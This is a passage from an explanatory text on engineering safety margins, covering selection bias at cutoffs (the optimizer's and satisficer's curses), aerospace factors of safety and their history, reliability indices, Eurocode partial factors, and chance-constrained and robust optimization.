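If the test catches 95% of unsafe variants, the chance that at least one passes would be 40% with ten unsafe variants and more than 99% with 100. The developer may have some safe variants too, but the two-step rule picks the best performer among those that pass. If the unsafe variants all perform better than the safe ones, the developer will choose an unsafe variant 92% of the time.

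Real tries are rarely independent. If the variants are nearly identical and the test makes the same error on each, the probability that at least one of the 50 passes is lower than the formula gives. But a developer who adjusts each failed variant in response to its test results may raise the chance of passing above 5% without making the product any safer. If every variant also had to pass a second, independent test, the probability that at least one of the 50 unsafe variants passed both would drop to about 12%.

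Decision analysts call a closely related problem the *optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that if a decision maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, its true value will on average be lower than its estimate. This happens even if each estimate, taken separately, is right on average, because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate if its value was overestimated.

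In their simplest example, three options are equally good and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 equally good options, it would be too high by about 2.

The effect weakens when one option is clearly better than the others, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives an average disappointment of 0.54, instead of 0.22, when the true values are one standard deviation apart. At three standard deviations it is 0.07.

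A cutoff produces the same bias. In *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, Kim and Jang (2026) consider a planner who estimates the cost of several strategies and discards those that seem to exceed the budget. The remaining strategies are disproportionately ones whose cost the planner underestimated, so the planner may recommend one that is over budget. Marks (2013) names this bias in *The Satisficer's Curse* and describes it as a more general version of the optimizer's curse, since it arises whenever someone chooses an option because its estimate exceeds a threshold.

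The two-step rule picks an option whose safety estimate exceeded the cutoff and whose performance estimate beat the others, so both estimates are likely to be too high.

Collecting more data makes the errors smaller, but it doesn't necessarily make them rarer. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that when people optimize against a sample of data, the probability of being too optimistic doesn't fall to zero as the sample grows. Similarly, making the vehicle's brakes more consistent made the overruns smaller, but they still happened half the time.

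The usual correction is to move each estimate towards the typical value for options of its kind, as in the calculation that turned a reading of 60 into an expected score of 58. This correction requires a reasonable idea of the typical value, which people testing a new kind of product may not have.

### If the cutoff is already conservative

Regulators often set a cutoff well on the safe side of the failure point, as they do for the temperature of reactor fuel. An option exactly at such a cutoff may be safe, and adding another margin may reduce performance without making it meaningfully safer.

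In an example from Patnaik and colleagues, a structure designed in the ordinary way, with the loads multiplied by 1.5, weighs 100 lb. A structure with a reliability of 50% would weigh about 67 lb, and one that failed once in 100,000 cases would weigh about 80 lb. The ordinary design is heavier than both, so it should be very reliable even though it has no slack against its own limit. The researchers chose these rough numbers to explain the shape of a graph, but the logic is sound, because the factor of 1.5 had already provided the margin.

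How much protection a conservative cutoff gives depends on how its distance from the failure point compares with the errors. For the component with a reading of 60, the probability of harm changes as follows:

| Failure point | Distance from the cutoff | Probability that the component is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 67% |
| 55 | 5 | 25% |
| 50 | 10 | 4% |

One in four components at a distance of 5 would still be unsafe, even though that distance equals the standard deviation of the instrument's errors.

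The same margin may also have to cover more than its designers intended. A regulator might set a cutoff conservatively because the material's strength varies, while a manufacturer relies on the same margin to absorb measurement errors. The margin might not be large enough for both. The IAEA recommends a written justification for every limit, and that is the natural place to check what the margin was meant to cover.

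The most serious failure occurs when a margin is large enough for typical options but too small for the chosen one. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, using three simulated systems: a methane reactor, a chemical plant and a city's water network. In each, an optimizer searched for the best design under a safety or production limit. The accurate simulator was too slow to use during the search, so the optimizer used a fast approximate model. The researchers then checked the chosen designs with the accurate simulator.

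They also tried adding a margin large enough to cover the model's error for about 90% of random designs. The table gives the share of chosen designs that violated the true limit.

| | Methane reactor | Chemical plant | Water network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 48.8% | 36.6% | 50.7% |
| Margin that covers about 90% of random designs | 48.5% | 35.2% | 48.5% |

The margin made almost no difference. In a follow-up experiment on the reactor and the chemical plant, margins of this kind covered the model's error for as few as 17% of the chosen designs.

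Being near the limit only partly explained why the margin covered the chosen designs less often. Thind and colleagues compared them with random designs equally close to the limit, and the margin covered the random ones more often in almost every run. The optimizer searches for designs that the model predicts are both good and acceptable, which leads it towards designs for which those predictions are too optimistic. When the researchers changed the objective to pull the optimizer away from the limit, coverage rose to 100% in 28 of 30 runs.

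A deliberately pessimistic model did not solve the problem either. In a later comparison, the researchers fitted models to overstate the danger at most training points and added an established type of margin that grows where the model is less certain. Even so, 33% of the chosen designs for the reactor, 34% for the chemical plant and 44% for the water network violated the true limit. A cutoff or model that is conservative for most options can still be too lenient for the one chosen.

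Finding out how often an option at the cutoff is unsafe requires checking options that the selection process actually chooses. Thind and colleagues had the optimizer solve 300 new problems with different costs, ran the accurate simulator on each chosen design and counted the violations. They wanted a violation rate of at most 12%, and to allow for chance they accepted a margin only if no more than 19 of the 300 designs failed. In further tests on new problems, the 22 accepted margins they checked had violation rates of at most 5%, while the eight rejected ones had rates between 13% and 20%.

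This check takes time because each of the 300 designs must be run through the slow simulator. The result applies only to similar problems solved in the same way, because a different optimizer may find different weaknesses in the model.

Someone making a single choice, such as a hospital buying one ventilator, cannot collect 300 winners but can retest the chosen option with a method that played no part in the selection. A result close to the original is reassuring, while a noticeably lower one suggests that the option passed partly by luck.

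## Setting a factor of safety

A factor of safety keeps a design away from its failure point by requiring it to bear a multiple of its expected load. The practice is older than powered flight. In *Factor of Safety*, a history of US Air Force practice, Muller and Schmid (1978) quote a 1900 letter in which Wilbur Wright told his father that his new machine would hold about five times his own weight.

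The same idea works for the vehicle that must stop within 40 m. With a factor of 1.5 on distance, its expected stopping distance can be at most 40/1.5, or 26.7 m, so its best allowed speed falls from 20 m/s to 16.3 m/s. At that speed, it stops in time if its brakes deliver at least two-thirds of their expected deceleration, or 3.33 m/s². The legal minimum for hot brakes on the heaviest goods vehicles is slightly lower, at 3.3 m/s². With that deceleration, the vehicle would need 40.4 m to stop and would hit the obstacle at about 1.6 m/s.

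A factor of safety means little without the quantity it applies to. A factor of 1.5 on speed would limit the vehicle to 13.3 m/s. At that speed it stops in 17.8 m, which is a factor of 2.25 on stopping distance.

### From the expected load to the design

Engineers first identify how a part could fail. A metal part can bend permanently or break, and the rules for airliners cover both. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls the highest load expected in service the *limit load*. Multiplying it by the factor of safety gives the *ultimate load*. The FAA's *Strength and deformation* (2010) requires an aircraft's structure to bear the limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

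Checking only for breakage can miss the more common failure, which may be permanent stretching. In an example from *Structural Deterministic Safety Factors Selection Criteria and Verification* (Verderaime, 1992), an aluminium weld designed to break only once in 10,000 uses would still stretch permanently in 44% of them.

The next step is to estimate the load. Aircraft manufacturers must check their methods of calculating loads against measurements in flight, unless they can show that the methods are reliable. Even a careful estimate can be too low. On the Space Shuttle's third flight, the wind changed direction between the last balloon measurement and the launch, which slightly overloaded one spot on a wing, but inspectors found no damage (Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*).

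To estimate the capacity, engineers test samples of the material and choose a strength that nearly all of it will exceed. They must be 95% confident that 99% of the material is stronger than an "A-basis" value, or that 90% is stronger than a "B-basis" value. Engineers with few samples have to choose a lower value, because those few may happen to be unusually strong.

Some engineers instead divide average strength by average load, which gives the same part a higher factor. Two factors are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same kind of estimate.

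The engineer then chooses the required factor and designs the part to meet it. Suppose an aircraft bracket has a limit load of 10 kilonewtons (kN) and a required factor of 1.5, so it must hold 15 kN. The first version would break at 18 kN, so it passes.

### Required factor, actual factor and "margin of safety"

The bracket's required factor is 1.5, but its actual factor is 18/10, or 1.8. Aerospace engineers compare the two with a third number, the *margin of safety*, which NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) defines in a formula equivalent to this one:

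margin of safety = actual factor / required factor − 1

For the first version of the bracket, that is 1.8/1.5 − 1 = 0.20. The table shows how the number changes if the designer trims the bracket, and again if the expected load then turns out to be higher.

| Bracket | Limit load | Breaks at | Actual factor | Margin of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 10 kN | 18 kN | 1.8 | +0.20 |
| Trimmed | 10 kN | 15 kN | 1.5 | 0 |
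| Trimmed, with a higher load | 12 kN | 15 kN | 1.25 | −0.17 |

In this sense, a margin of safety is the amount by which a part's strength exceeds the required strength, divided by the required strength. A part with a margin of zero passes, and the trimmed bracket, whose margin is zero, can still bear 50% more than its limit load.

A part with a negative margin misses the requirement, but it may still be strong enough for the loads it bears. *White Paper on Factors of Safety* (Raju, Stadler and colleagues, 2012) describes how NASA dealt with a negative margin on the vertical tail of the shuttle Columbia in 1999. Engineers changed the shuttle's ascent path to limit the load on the tail. Data from further flights gave them a better estimate of that load, and they eventually lifted the restriction.

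"Margin of safety" can mean something different outside aerospace. According to Raju and colleagues, many mechanical engineering textbooks define it as the actual factor minus one, which would give the trimmed bracket a margin of 0.5 instead of zero. Someone who reads that a part has "zero margin of safety" needs to know which definition the writer used, because under the textbook one the part would break just above its expected load.

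### Why the surplus disappears

The required factor of safety is itself a cutoff, so optimization pushes the design to it. If a lighter bracket is better and every gram removed makes it weaker, the best bracket that meets the requirement breaks at exactly 15 kN. The factor of safety falls from 1.8 to 1.5, and the margin of safety falls to zero.

Engineers have strong reasons to trim in this way. Zipay and colleagues report that NASA budgeted $10,000 a pound to remove weight from Apollo's spacecraft, and $50,000 a pound for the Shuttle. At those prices, a part with a comfortable margin of safety is an obvious place to cut weight.

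The bracket breaks 5 kN above its limit load only because the requirement is well above the limit load. If the rule had required the bracket to hold only 10 kN, the optimizer would have trimmed it until it broke at 10 kN. A manager who wants an actual factor of 1.8 therefore has to require 1.8.

Zipay and colleagues give a simple model of how much protection the required factor provides after all this trimming. They assume that loads follow a normal distribution and that every aircraft breaks at exactly the ultimate load. Suppose the loads vary around zero, and the limit load is three standard deviations away. The chance that a given load breaks the aircraft is then:

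| Required factor | Chance of breaking |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,350 in a million |
| 1.25 | 88 in a million |
| 1.4 | 13 in a million |
| 1.5 | 3.4 in a million |

The model leaves out weak parts and many other causes of failure, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the figures themselves. Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 makes a break about four times as likely. Based on aluminium aeroplanes from 1930 to 1950, Zipay and colleagues estimate that the same change would reduce an aircraft's structural weight by only 4%, and that lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.25 would reduce it by 10.5%.

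### Loading a wing to 150%

So far the actual factor is only a calculation, so manufacturers check it by bending a real wing in a test rig. If the wing has a limit load of 100 tonnes, engineers first apply 100 tonnes to check that the wing does not bend permanently and that the forces spread through it as they calculated. They then raise the load to 150 tonnes and hold it there for at least three seconds.

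A wing that broke at 140 tonnes would fail the test, even though it had carried 40% more than the highest load expected in service. Its factor of safety would be 1.4 instead of the required 1.5. The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014) advises the manufacturer to find out why such a part broke. How much more testing the part needs depends on how well the manufacturer understands the failure.

The FAA also recommends an investigation when the measurements differ from the calculations, even if nothing broke. Testing every part under every load is impractical, so most of the evidence for an aircraft's strength comes from calculation. A calculation error found in the wing test may also affect parts that nobody tested.

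The test wing may also be stronger than the wings built after it. If a manufacturer relies on tests alone for a metal part with no backup, the FAA accepts an extra factor of 1.15 to cover variation in the material. A part with an ultimate load of 150 tonnes would then have to hold 172.5 tonnes.

Spacecraft builders often cannot afford a separate copy to break in testing. NASA allows them to test the spacecraft that will fly, at 1.2 times the limit load. That test must not damage it, so NASA requires a factor of at least 1.25 against permanent deformation in metal structures, instead of the usual 1.0. However, the test does not directly check the required factor of 1.4 against breaking.

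Zipay and colleagues found that many spacecraft designers treated a factor of 2.0 as permission to skip testing. Early in the Shuttle programme, NASA had accepted that factor for modifications to Air Force payloads that had already passed their tests, and similar allowances later appeared elsewhere. Zipay and colleagues call the practice unacceptable because a high factor cannot make up for misunderstanding how forces travel through a structure. NASA's standard also states that a larger factor does not by itself justify skipping the test.

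### Required factors in different fields

Required factors of safety vary widely. *Links between the factor-of-safety and the reliability methods of design*, by Latcha and Der Hovanesian, gives typical values from 1.1 to more than 20. The table compares several from aircraft, spacecraft and road transport. The road figure comes from a US rule for tankers that carry hazardous materials, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Supporting and anchoring* (2024).

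| Structure | Required factor | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle's external fuel tank, under highly predictable loads | 1.25 | Raju and colleagues |
| Metal spacecraft structures | 1.4 | NASA |
| Airliners | 1.5 | FAA |
| Joints and other irregular areas in safety-critical composite spacecraft structures | 2.0 | NASA |
| Supports that hold the tank on a road tanker | 4 | J. J. Keller |

The factors apply to different estimates of load and strength, so the tanker's supports are not necessarily 2.7 times as safe as an airliner's wing. Some of the differences between the factors have clear reasons.

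Predictable loads need a smaller factor of safety. On the Shuttle's external tank, NASA required a factor of 1.25 for steady thrust and weight, and 1.4 for loads that were harder to predict. If at least 75% of the load on a part during ascent was steady, engineers took a weighted average of the two factors. Otherwise, they used 1.4. With 80% steady load, for example, the required factor was 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1.28.

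The material also matters, partly because some materials give more warning than others. An overloaded metal part often bends before it breaks, so inspectors can find the damage and repair it. Glass gives little warning, and its strength depends on tiny cracks that grow with time and moisture. For windows and other glass that must hold pressure for long periods, NASA therefore requires engineers to calculate how cracks will grow rather than rely on a simple factor. NASA uses its factor of 2.0 for irregular areas in composites because the stress there is hard to calculate.

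Extra weight costs much more to carry on a spacecraft than on a road vehicle. A few more kilograms of steel under a tank cost a haulier little, which probably helps explain why a factor of 4 is acceptable there. The same factor throughout an aircraft might make it too heavy to be useful.

Lower factors also depend on better control of loads and manufacturing. NASA's values apply only if builders know the loads well and follow aerospace manufacturing standards, and builders generally have to test every composite part that will fly. When NASA accepted 1.4 instead of 1.5 for spacecraft, it also updated the flight software on launch day to limit loads during ascent, and restricted manoeuvres during re-entry. Another industry that used 1.4 without these precautions would get less protection.

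The consequences of failure also affect the factor, though less consistently. NASA allows the factor of 2.0 for irregular composite areas to fall to 1.4 or 1.5 if safety does not depend on the part. But it generally sets the same factors for crewed and uncrewed spacecraft. According to Zipay and colleagues, engineers from both kinds of programme agreed that going below 1.4 saved too little weight to justify the added risk.

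### Where the aircraft figure came from

The factor of 1.5 for aircraft began as a judgement about how pilots flew. In the 1920s, American designers assumed a factor of about 2, which Muller and Schmid describe as more of an opinion, based on limited data. In 1924 flight tests, James Doolittle reached 7.8 g in a fighter designed for 8.5 g, which left an actual factor of 1.09.

In 1930, the US Army Air Corps began adding 50% to the calculated loads on aircraft tails. In flight tests reported that year, the loads on one fighter's tail reached about two-thirds of the design loads. One report assumed a factor of 2 and concluded that the design loads should be higher. Another assumed a factor of 1.5 and found that the same measurements supported it, but neither could show from the data which factor was right.

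By then, aircraft regularly flew at two-thirds of their design load without damage, so a factor of 1.5 seemed sufficient. It also let pilots use more of an aircraft's strength than a factor of 2 would have, and it required no changes to existing aircraft. The Air Corps formally required it for whole aircraft in March 1934. One of the engineers who wrote the Air Corps' requirements later said the factor came from an opinion of what was representative of service flying. The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards*, part of a continuously updated online version of the US regulations.

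Published strengths for the aluminium alloy 17ST contradict a popular alternative account of where the figure came from. In that account, given by Verderaime and by Raju and colleagues, engineers adopted 1.5 because 17ST, a common alloy, broke at 1.5 times the stress at which it began to deform permanently. Zipay and colleagues list 17ST sheet at 55,000 pounds per square inch for breaking and 32,000 for permanent deformation, a ratio of 1.72. A newer alloy, 24ST, did have a ratio close to 1.5, but the Air Corps had already adopted the factor for tails before it began using that alloy.

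### Freudenthal's complaint

This history makes the safety factor easy to criticize. Alfred Freudenthal, a pioneer of structural reliability, thought it absurd to keep refining the analysis of stresses if engineers then compared the results with a crudely derived limit. Elishakoff (2001), in *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability*, quotes him as saying that they get this limit by dividing doubtful material values by "still more dubious empirical numbers called safety factors".

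Lowering the factor of safety from 1.5 to 1.4 raises the allowed load by 7%. If nobody can say why 1.5 is better than 1.4, improving the stress calculation by 1% seems a poor use of an engineer's time.

The usual defence is that the factor also covers what the calculation leaves out. One of the early reports on tail loads described the extra 50% as an allowance for imperfect materials, approximate analysis and a general lack of knowledge about loads. In 1939, a senior Air Corps engineer considered lowering the factor because newer alloys deformed permanently only at stresses closer to their breaking point. He took no action after hearing that the factor also allowed for metal fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in metal thickness.

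Refined analysis is still worthwhile on this view, because it finds errors that a factor may not cover. Verderaime writes that investigations have traced most structural failures to incomplete analysis and poor reasoning that engineers could have avoided. But every model simplifies the physics, so the factor has to cover the error that remains even after the engineers' best analysis.

This defence would be stronger if engineers agreed on what the factor covers. Two groups that both include NASA engineers give nearly opposite answers:

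| Problem | Raju and colleagues | Zipay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loads above the limit load | Not covered | Covered |
| Limitations of the analysis | Covered | Not covered |
| Ordinary variation in materials | Covered | Not covered |
| Serious manufacturing faults | Not covered | Not covered |

The 1939 defence shows that engineers used the factor to cover inaccurate analysis before they had computer models. Zipay and colleagues argue that the factor cannot have been meant to correct those models because it is older. That is true of the software, but not of inaccurate analysis in general.

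Suppose a part has a factor of safety of 1.5. One team estimates loads loosely because it expects the factor to cover them, and another simplifies the stress analysis for the same reason. Each may be relying on the whole 50% margin. If the actual load is 25% above the limit load and the part is 20% weaker than calculated, the part breaks, because it can hold only 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times the limit load.

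Freudenthal's criticism therefore applies most strongly to a factor that nobody has explained. A rough number can be reasonable if engineers list the errors it has to cover and check that it is large enough for all of them together. The rule for the Shuttle's external tank was a step toward this because it tied the factor to how well engineers could predict the load. A standard for rocket engines that NASA (2025) approved on 31 December still sets minimum factors of safety.

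## Sizing a design margin from the uncertainty

A factor of safety of 1.5 gives good protection if loads and strengths hardly vary, but the protection becomes poor as the variation grows. Engineers who can estimate the variation can calculate how often a part will fail. To size a design margin, they start from an acceptable risk of failure and calculate how much extra strength is needed to meet it.

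### One factor, two risks

Suppose a steel rod's average strength is 1.5 times its average load, and both vary. The *relative spread* of a quantity is its standard deviation divided by its average. Let v_R be the relative spread of the strength, v_S the relative spread of the load, and n the factor of safety.

1. If the average load counts as 1, the average strength is n, and the average gap between them is n − 1.
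2. The standard deviation of the load is v_S, and that of the strength is n·v_R.
3. If load and strength vary independently, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the gap is √(n²v_R² + v_S²).

Dividing the average gap by its standard deviation gives the *reliability index*, β:

β = (n − 1)/√(n²v_R² + v_S²)

The rod breaks when the gap falls below zero, which is β standard deviations below its average. If load and strength follow normal distributions, β alone determines how often that happens. For a factor of 1.5:

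| Spread of strength | Spread of load | β | Chance of breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 4.0 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 20% | 2.0 | 2 in 100 |

Doubling both spreads makes the rod about 700 times as likely to break, with no change to its factor of safety.

An index of zero means the average gap is zero, so the chance of failure is 50%, as it was for the vehicle at its cutoff. According to Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026), an index of 2.33 corresponds to a failure probability of 1 in 100, 3.09 to 1 in 1,000, and 4.26 to 1 in 100,000.

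The factor in this formula compares averages, so it is not directly comparable with the aircraft factor of 1.5.

### From an acceptable risk to a factor

Elishakoff also solves the equation for the factor. In a slightly rearranged form, the result is:

n = [1 + √(1 − (1 − β²v_R²)(1 − β²v_S²))]/(1 − β²v_R²)

For a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the rod needs a factor of about 1.38 if the spreads are 5% and 10%, and about 1.84 if they are 10% and 20%. With an average load of 10 kN, the design margin is 3.8 kN in the first case and 8.4 kN in the second. A standard factor of 1.5 would make the rod heavier than necessary in the first case and too weak in the second.

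The formula also shows which uncertainty is worth reducing. If better measurements halved the load's spread from 20% to 10%, the required factor would fall from 1.84 to 1.58. Halving the strength's spread instead, from 10% to 5%, would lower the factor only to 1.67. An engineer can compare the cost of the measurements with the cost of the steel they would save.

If the strength is known exactly, Elishakoff's formula becomes much simpler:

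n = 1 + β·v_S

For a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, a load with a 10% spread then needs a factor of 1.31, and a load with a 20% spread needs 1.62.

Uncertain strength is harder to deal with because a thicker rod has a larger spread in kilonewtons as well as a higher average. Elishakoff shows that the index can never reach 1/v_R, however large the safety factor. For a material whose strength has a spread of 30%, the limit is 3.33, so no safety factor could achieve a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. This limit comes partly from assuming a normal distribution, which gives such a material a 4 in 10,000 chance of having a strength below zero. Engineers often use a lognormal distribution instead, because real strengths cannot be negative.

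### How building codes hide the calculation

The committees that write building codes choose a target reliability index and translate it into *partial factors*, separate factors for loads and for strengths, so most structural engineers never calculate the index themselves. They multiply each load by its factor, divide each strength by its factor, and check that the reduced strength is at least as large as the increased load.

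Codes used to rely on a single overall safety factor, which code writers adjusted by experience. *On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024) gives an example from Britain, where the factor for reinforcing steel was 2.0 in the early 20th century. In 1939, the British Standards Institution lowered it to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension because of a wartime steel shortage. After the war, engineers considered the lower values reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both.

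The method that Köhler (2020) describes in *Calibration* derives partial factors from the target. Here it is for the rod with spreads of 5% and 10%, and a target index of 3.8:

1. The formula for n gives an overall factor of 1.47.
2. Each side gets a weight, which is its own standard deviation divided by that of the gap. The weight is 0.59 for the strength and 0.81 for the load.
3. The design load is above the average load by the target times the weight times the spread: 3.8 × 0.81 × 10%, or 31%.
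4. The design strength is below the average strength by 3.8 × 0.59 × 5%, or 11%.
5. Engineers usually start from a strength that 95% of samples exceed, which is already 8% below the average here. Dividing it by 1.03 gives the design strength.

The partial factors are therefore 1.31 for the load and 1.03 for the strength. The designer never uses a probability, but a rod that only just passes has a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000.

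The weights in step 2 depend on the size of the rod, which is what the designer is trying to find. The Eurocodes, Europe's common structural design codes, avoid this circularity by using standardized weights. This makes the codes easier to use, but many designs end up above or below the target.

Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, gives the Eurocode targets for a working life of 50 years:

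| Consequences of failure | Target index | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.3 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Medium | 3.8 | 7 in 100,000 |
| High | 4.3 | 9 in a million |

According to Formichi's *EN 1990 Eurocode* (2025), the second generation of the codes keeps 3.8 as its central value, but national authorities set the target. BSI's *Eurocode* states that the first generation remains the applicable standard in Britain until it is withdrawn on 30 March 2028.

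To interpret a target index, you need to know the period it covers. *Target Reliability*, by the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of experts, recommends a one-year index of 4.2 for the most common kind of structure. If failures in different years were independent, 50 such years would give a failure probability of about 7 in 10,000, or an index of 3.2, which is less strict than 3.8.

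JCSS's targets, which range from 3.1 to 4.7, also depend on the cost of making a structure safer. JCSS recommends a lower target if the load or the strength has a spread above 40%, because high reliability would then cost too much. In the simple formula, for example, reducing the failure probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 adds 0.12 to the factor if the load's spread is 10%, and 0.47 if it is 40%. The recommendation makes economic sense, but it means accepting more risk from the structures whose loads engineers understand least.

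Neither the Eurocodes nor JCSS's targets account for gross human error, such as a misread drawing, which codes rely on checking and inspection to prevent. The share of real structures that fail may therefore be higher than the target.

### Did the partial factors hit the target?

The Eurocodes' standard factors are 1.35 for permanent loads, such as a building's own weight, and 1.5 for variable loads, such as snow. A beam with a permanent load of 100 kN and a variable load of 50 kN must therefore bear 1.35 × 100 + 1.5 × 50 = 210 kN, after the designer divides its strength by the factor for its material.

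*Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) calculated the reliability index for 810 combinations of material, type of failure and load. Under the strictest of the code's three alternative rules for combining loads, the weighted average was 3.74, close to the target of 3.8. But individual designs ranged from 2.4 (about 8 failures in 1,000) to 4.5 (about 3 in a million).

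The range is wide partly because wind, snow and people on a floor all get the same factor, although some are much harder to predict than others. When the researchers chose a separate factor for each, they got 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for floor loads, while the factor for permanent loads fell to 1.19. These values roughly halved the standard deviation of the index, from 0.46 to 0.24.

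The second-generation codes keep the factors of 1.35 and 1.5. Formichi, who chairs the committee responsible for the codes, quotes three reasons for caution from a background report: doubts about the theory, a track record that shows no urgent need, and the possible economic consequences. The track record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a million structures met the target exactly, about 70 would fail in 50 years, or one or two a year. A record with so few failures might show that structures are safe overall, but it could easily fail to show that roofs under heavy snow are less safe than the rest. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes the discussion about targets and factors as ongoing.

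### Tails nobody has observed

The main objection to these calculations is that very small probabilities depend on the tails of the distributions, where there is almost no data. To be 95% confident that a part fails less than once in 100,000 loads, an engineer would need to observe about 300,000 independent loads without a failure.

Without such data, the engineer has to assume a shape for the tail. Elishakoff's formulas show how much the safety factor depends on that shape. The table gives the factor required for a rod of known strength under a load with a spread of 10%. An extreme-value distribution, which engineers often use for the largest wind or snow load in a period, has a longer upper tail than a normal one.

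| Accepted failure probability | Factor for a normal load | Factor for an extreme-value load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.31 | 1.49 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.43 | 1.85 |

The two distributions have the same average and spread, and a few dozen measurements might not be enough to distinguish them. But a rod designed for 1 failure in 100,000 under a normally distributed load would fail about once in 420 times if the load followed the extreme-value distribution.

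Vrouwenvelder replies that calculating the failure probability is a way to support decisions, such as which design to build or when to repair a bridge, and "is not a goal" in itself. Because data are scarce, Vrouwenvelder reads the probability as a degree of belief instead of a prediction of how often structures will fail.

Köhler and colleagues similarly warn that their absolute values depend on their assumptions, and consider the differences between designs more robust. The warning is justified, because *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* reports average indices generally above the target, whereas Köhler and colleagues found averages below it under all three rules for combining loads (3.74, 3.51 and 3.48). Both studies found large scatter between designs.

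Comparisons are reliable only if the same error affects both designs. Suppose a crane hook has a factor of 1.40 and a load spread of 10%, while a roof bracket has a factor of 1.84 and a load spread of 20%. If both strengths are known, the indices are 4.0 and 4.2, so the bracket seems safer. If both loads follow extreme-value distributions, the bracket is still safer, although both parts fail about 100 to 200 times as often as calculated. But if only the bracket's load does, the bracket is about 80 times as likely to fail as the hook. An engineer can therefore trust a comparison between two versions of the same bracket much more than a comparison between a bracket and a hook.

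### Optimizing under a probability limit

In *reliability-based design optimization*, the designer replaces the original limit with a limit on the probability of breaking it:

maximize performance subject to failure probability ≤ p

Agarwal and colleagues describe setting either a separate p for each way the design could fail or a single p for the whole system. Separate limits are easier to handle, but the risks add up. Five limits of 1 in 1,000 could together allow almost five failures in 1,000.

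Traditionally, the computer runs an outer loop that changes the design and an inner loop that estimates each new design's failure probability. The inner loop usually searches for the most likely combination of loads and strengths that would cause a failure, and estimates the probability from that combination's distance from the average. This method can take a lot of computing time, and the estimate can be wrong if the boundary between safety and failure is strongly curved.

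As with any other active cutoff, the best design then sits at p. For spreads of 5% and 10%, the lightest rod that fails at most 1 time in 1,000 has a factor of 1.38, and it fails exactly 1 time in 1,000. This rod has a margin against breaking but none against a mistake in the calculated probability. If the true spreads are 10% and 20%, it will break about 6% of the time.

A designer who hasn't chosen p can minimize the expected total cost, which Duke University defines as the cost of building plus the failure probability times the cost of a failure. Suppose each 0.1 added to the rod's factor costs £100, and a failure costs £1 million. For spreads of 5% and 10%, the expected total cost is lowest at a factor of 1.50. If a failure costs only £10,000, it is lowest at 1.31, where the rod fails about 4 times in 1,000.

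This approach is more controversial when failure could kill people, because it requires putting a price on a life. Vrouwenvelder notes that there may also be ethical or legal reasons to limit the risk to people. That limit would take precedence whenever the cheapest design was too dangerous.

### Chance constraints

Researchers in optimization call a limit on the probability of a violation a *chance constraint*. Ben-Tal and colleagues trace the idea to a 1958 paper. If the errors are normal, the designer can replace the probability with an ordinary inequality:

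average capacity − average load ≥ z × (standard deviation of the gap)

Here z is the index for the accepted probability, such as 3.09 for 1 in 1,000. The right-hand side is the design margin.

For the vehicle that must stop within 40 m, the capacity is the deceleration its brakes deliver, and the load is the deceleration it needs, v²/80. Suppose the brakes deliver 5 m/s² on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². For a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the constraint is:

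v²/80 ≤ 5 − 3.09 × 0.5, so v ≤ 16.6 m/s

That is close to the 16.3 m/s allowed by a factor of 1.5 on stopping distance. But if the standard deviation were 1 m/s², the chance constraint would lower the speed to 12.4 m/s. The factor would still allow 16.3 m/s, and at that speed the vehicle would overrun on almost 5% of its stops.

To use a chance constraint, the designer needs to know the distribution of the errors. Knowing only the average and the standard deviation gives a much weaker guarantee. At 16.6 m/s, some distributions with the same average and standard deviation would make the vehicle overrun on almost 10% of its stops, instead of 0.1%. To keep overruns to 0.1% of stops for every such distribution, z would have to be 31.6 instead of 3.09, and no speed would meet the constraint.

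Ben-Tal and colleagues argue that designers can rarely identify the distribution when many quantities vary together, because this usually takes unrealistically many observations. They also question what a probability means for someone who faces a risk only once, such as a person with a single pension, who either gets enough money or doesn't. A call centre that serves thousands of people, by contrast, can expect to satisfy the share of callers it promised to.

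### Robust optimization

In *robust optimization*, the designer specifies an *uncertainty set* containing every value the uncertain quantities might take, without assigning probabilities to those values. The designer then finds the best option that meets its limits for every value in the set.

Suppose the vehicle's operator believes the brakes will always deliver at least 3.3 m/s². The vehicle must stop within 40 m even at that deceleration, so its best speed is 16.2 m/s. The operator needs to know the worst credible deceleration, but not how often it occurs.

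The guarantee holds only for values in the set. At 16.2 m/s, the vehicle has no distance to spare when its brakes deliver 3.3 m/s², and it will overrun on an icy road where they deliver less. Choosing the set is therefore a safety decision. Ben-Tal and colleagues note that engineers often thicken the bars of a railway bridge by 30% to 50% to allow for modeling errors and rare conditions. In robust optimization, they can get a similar effect by enlarging the set.

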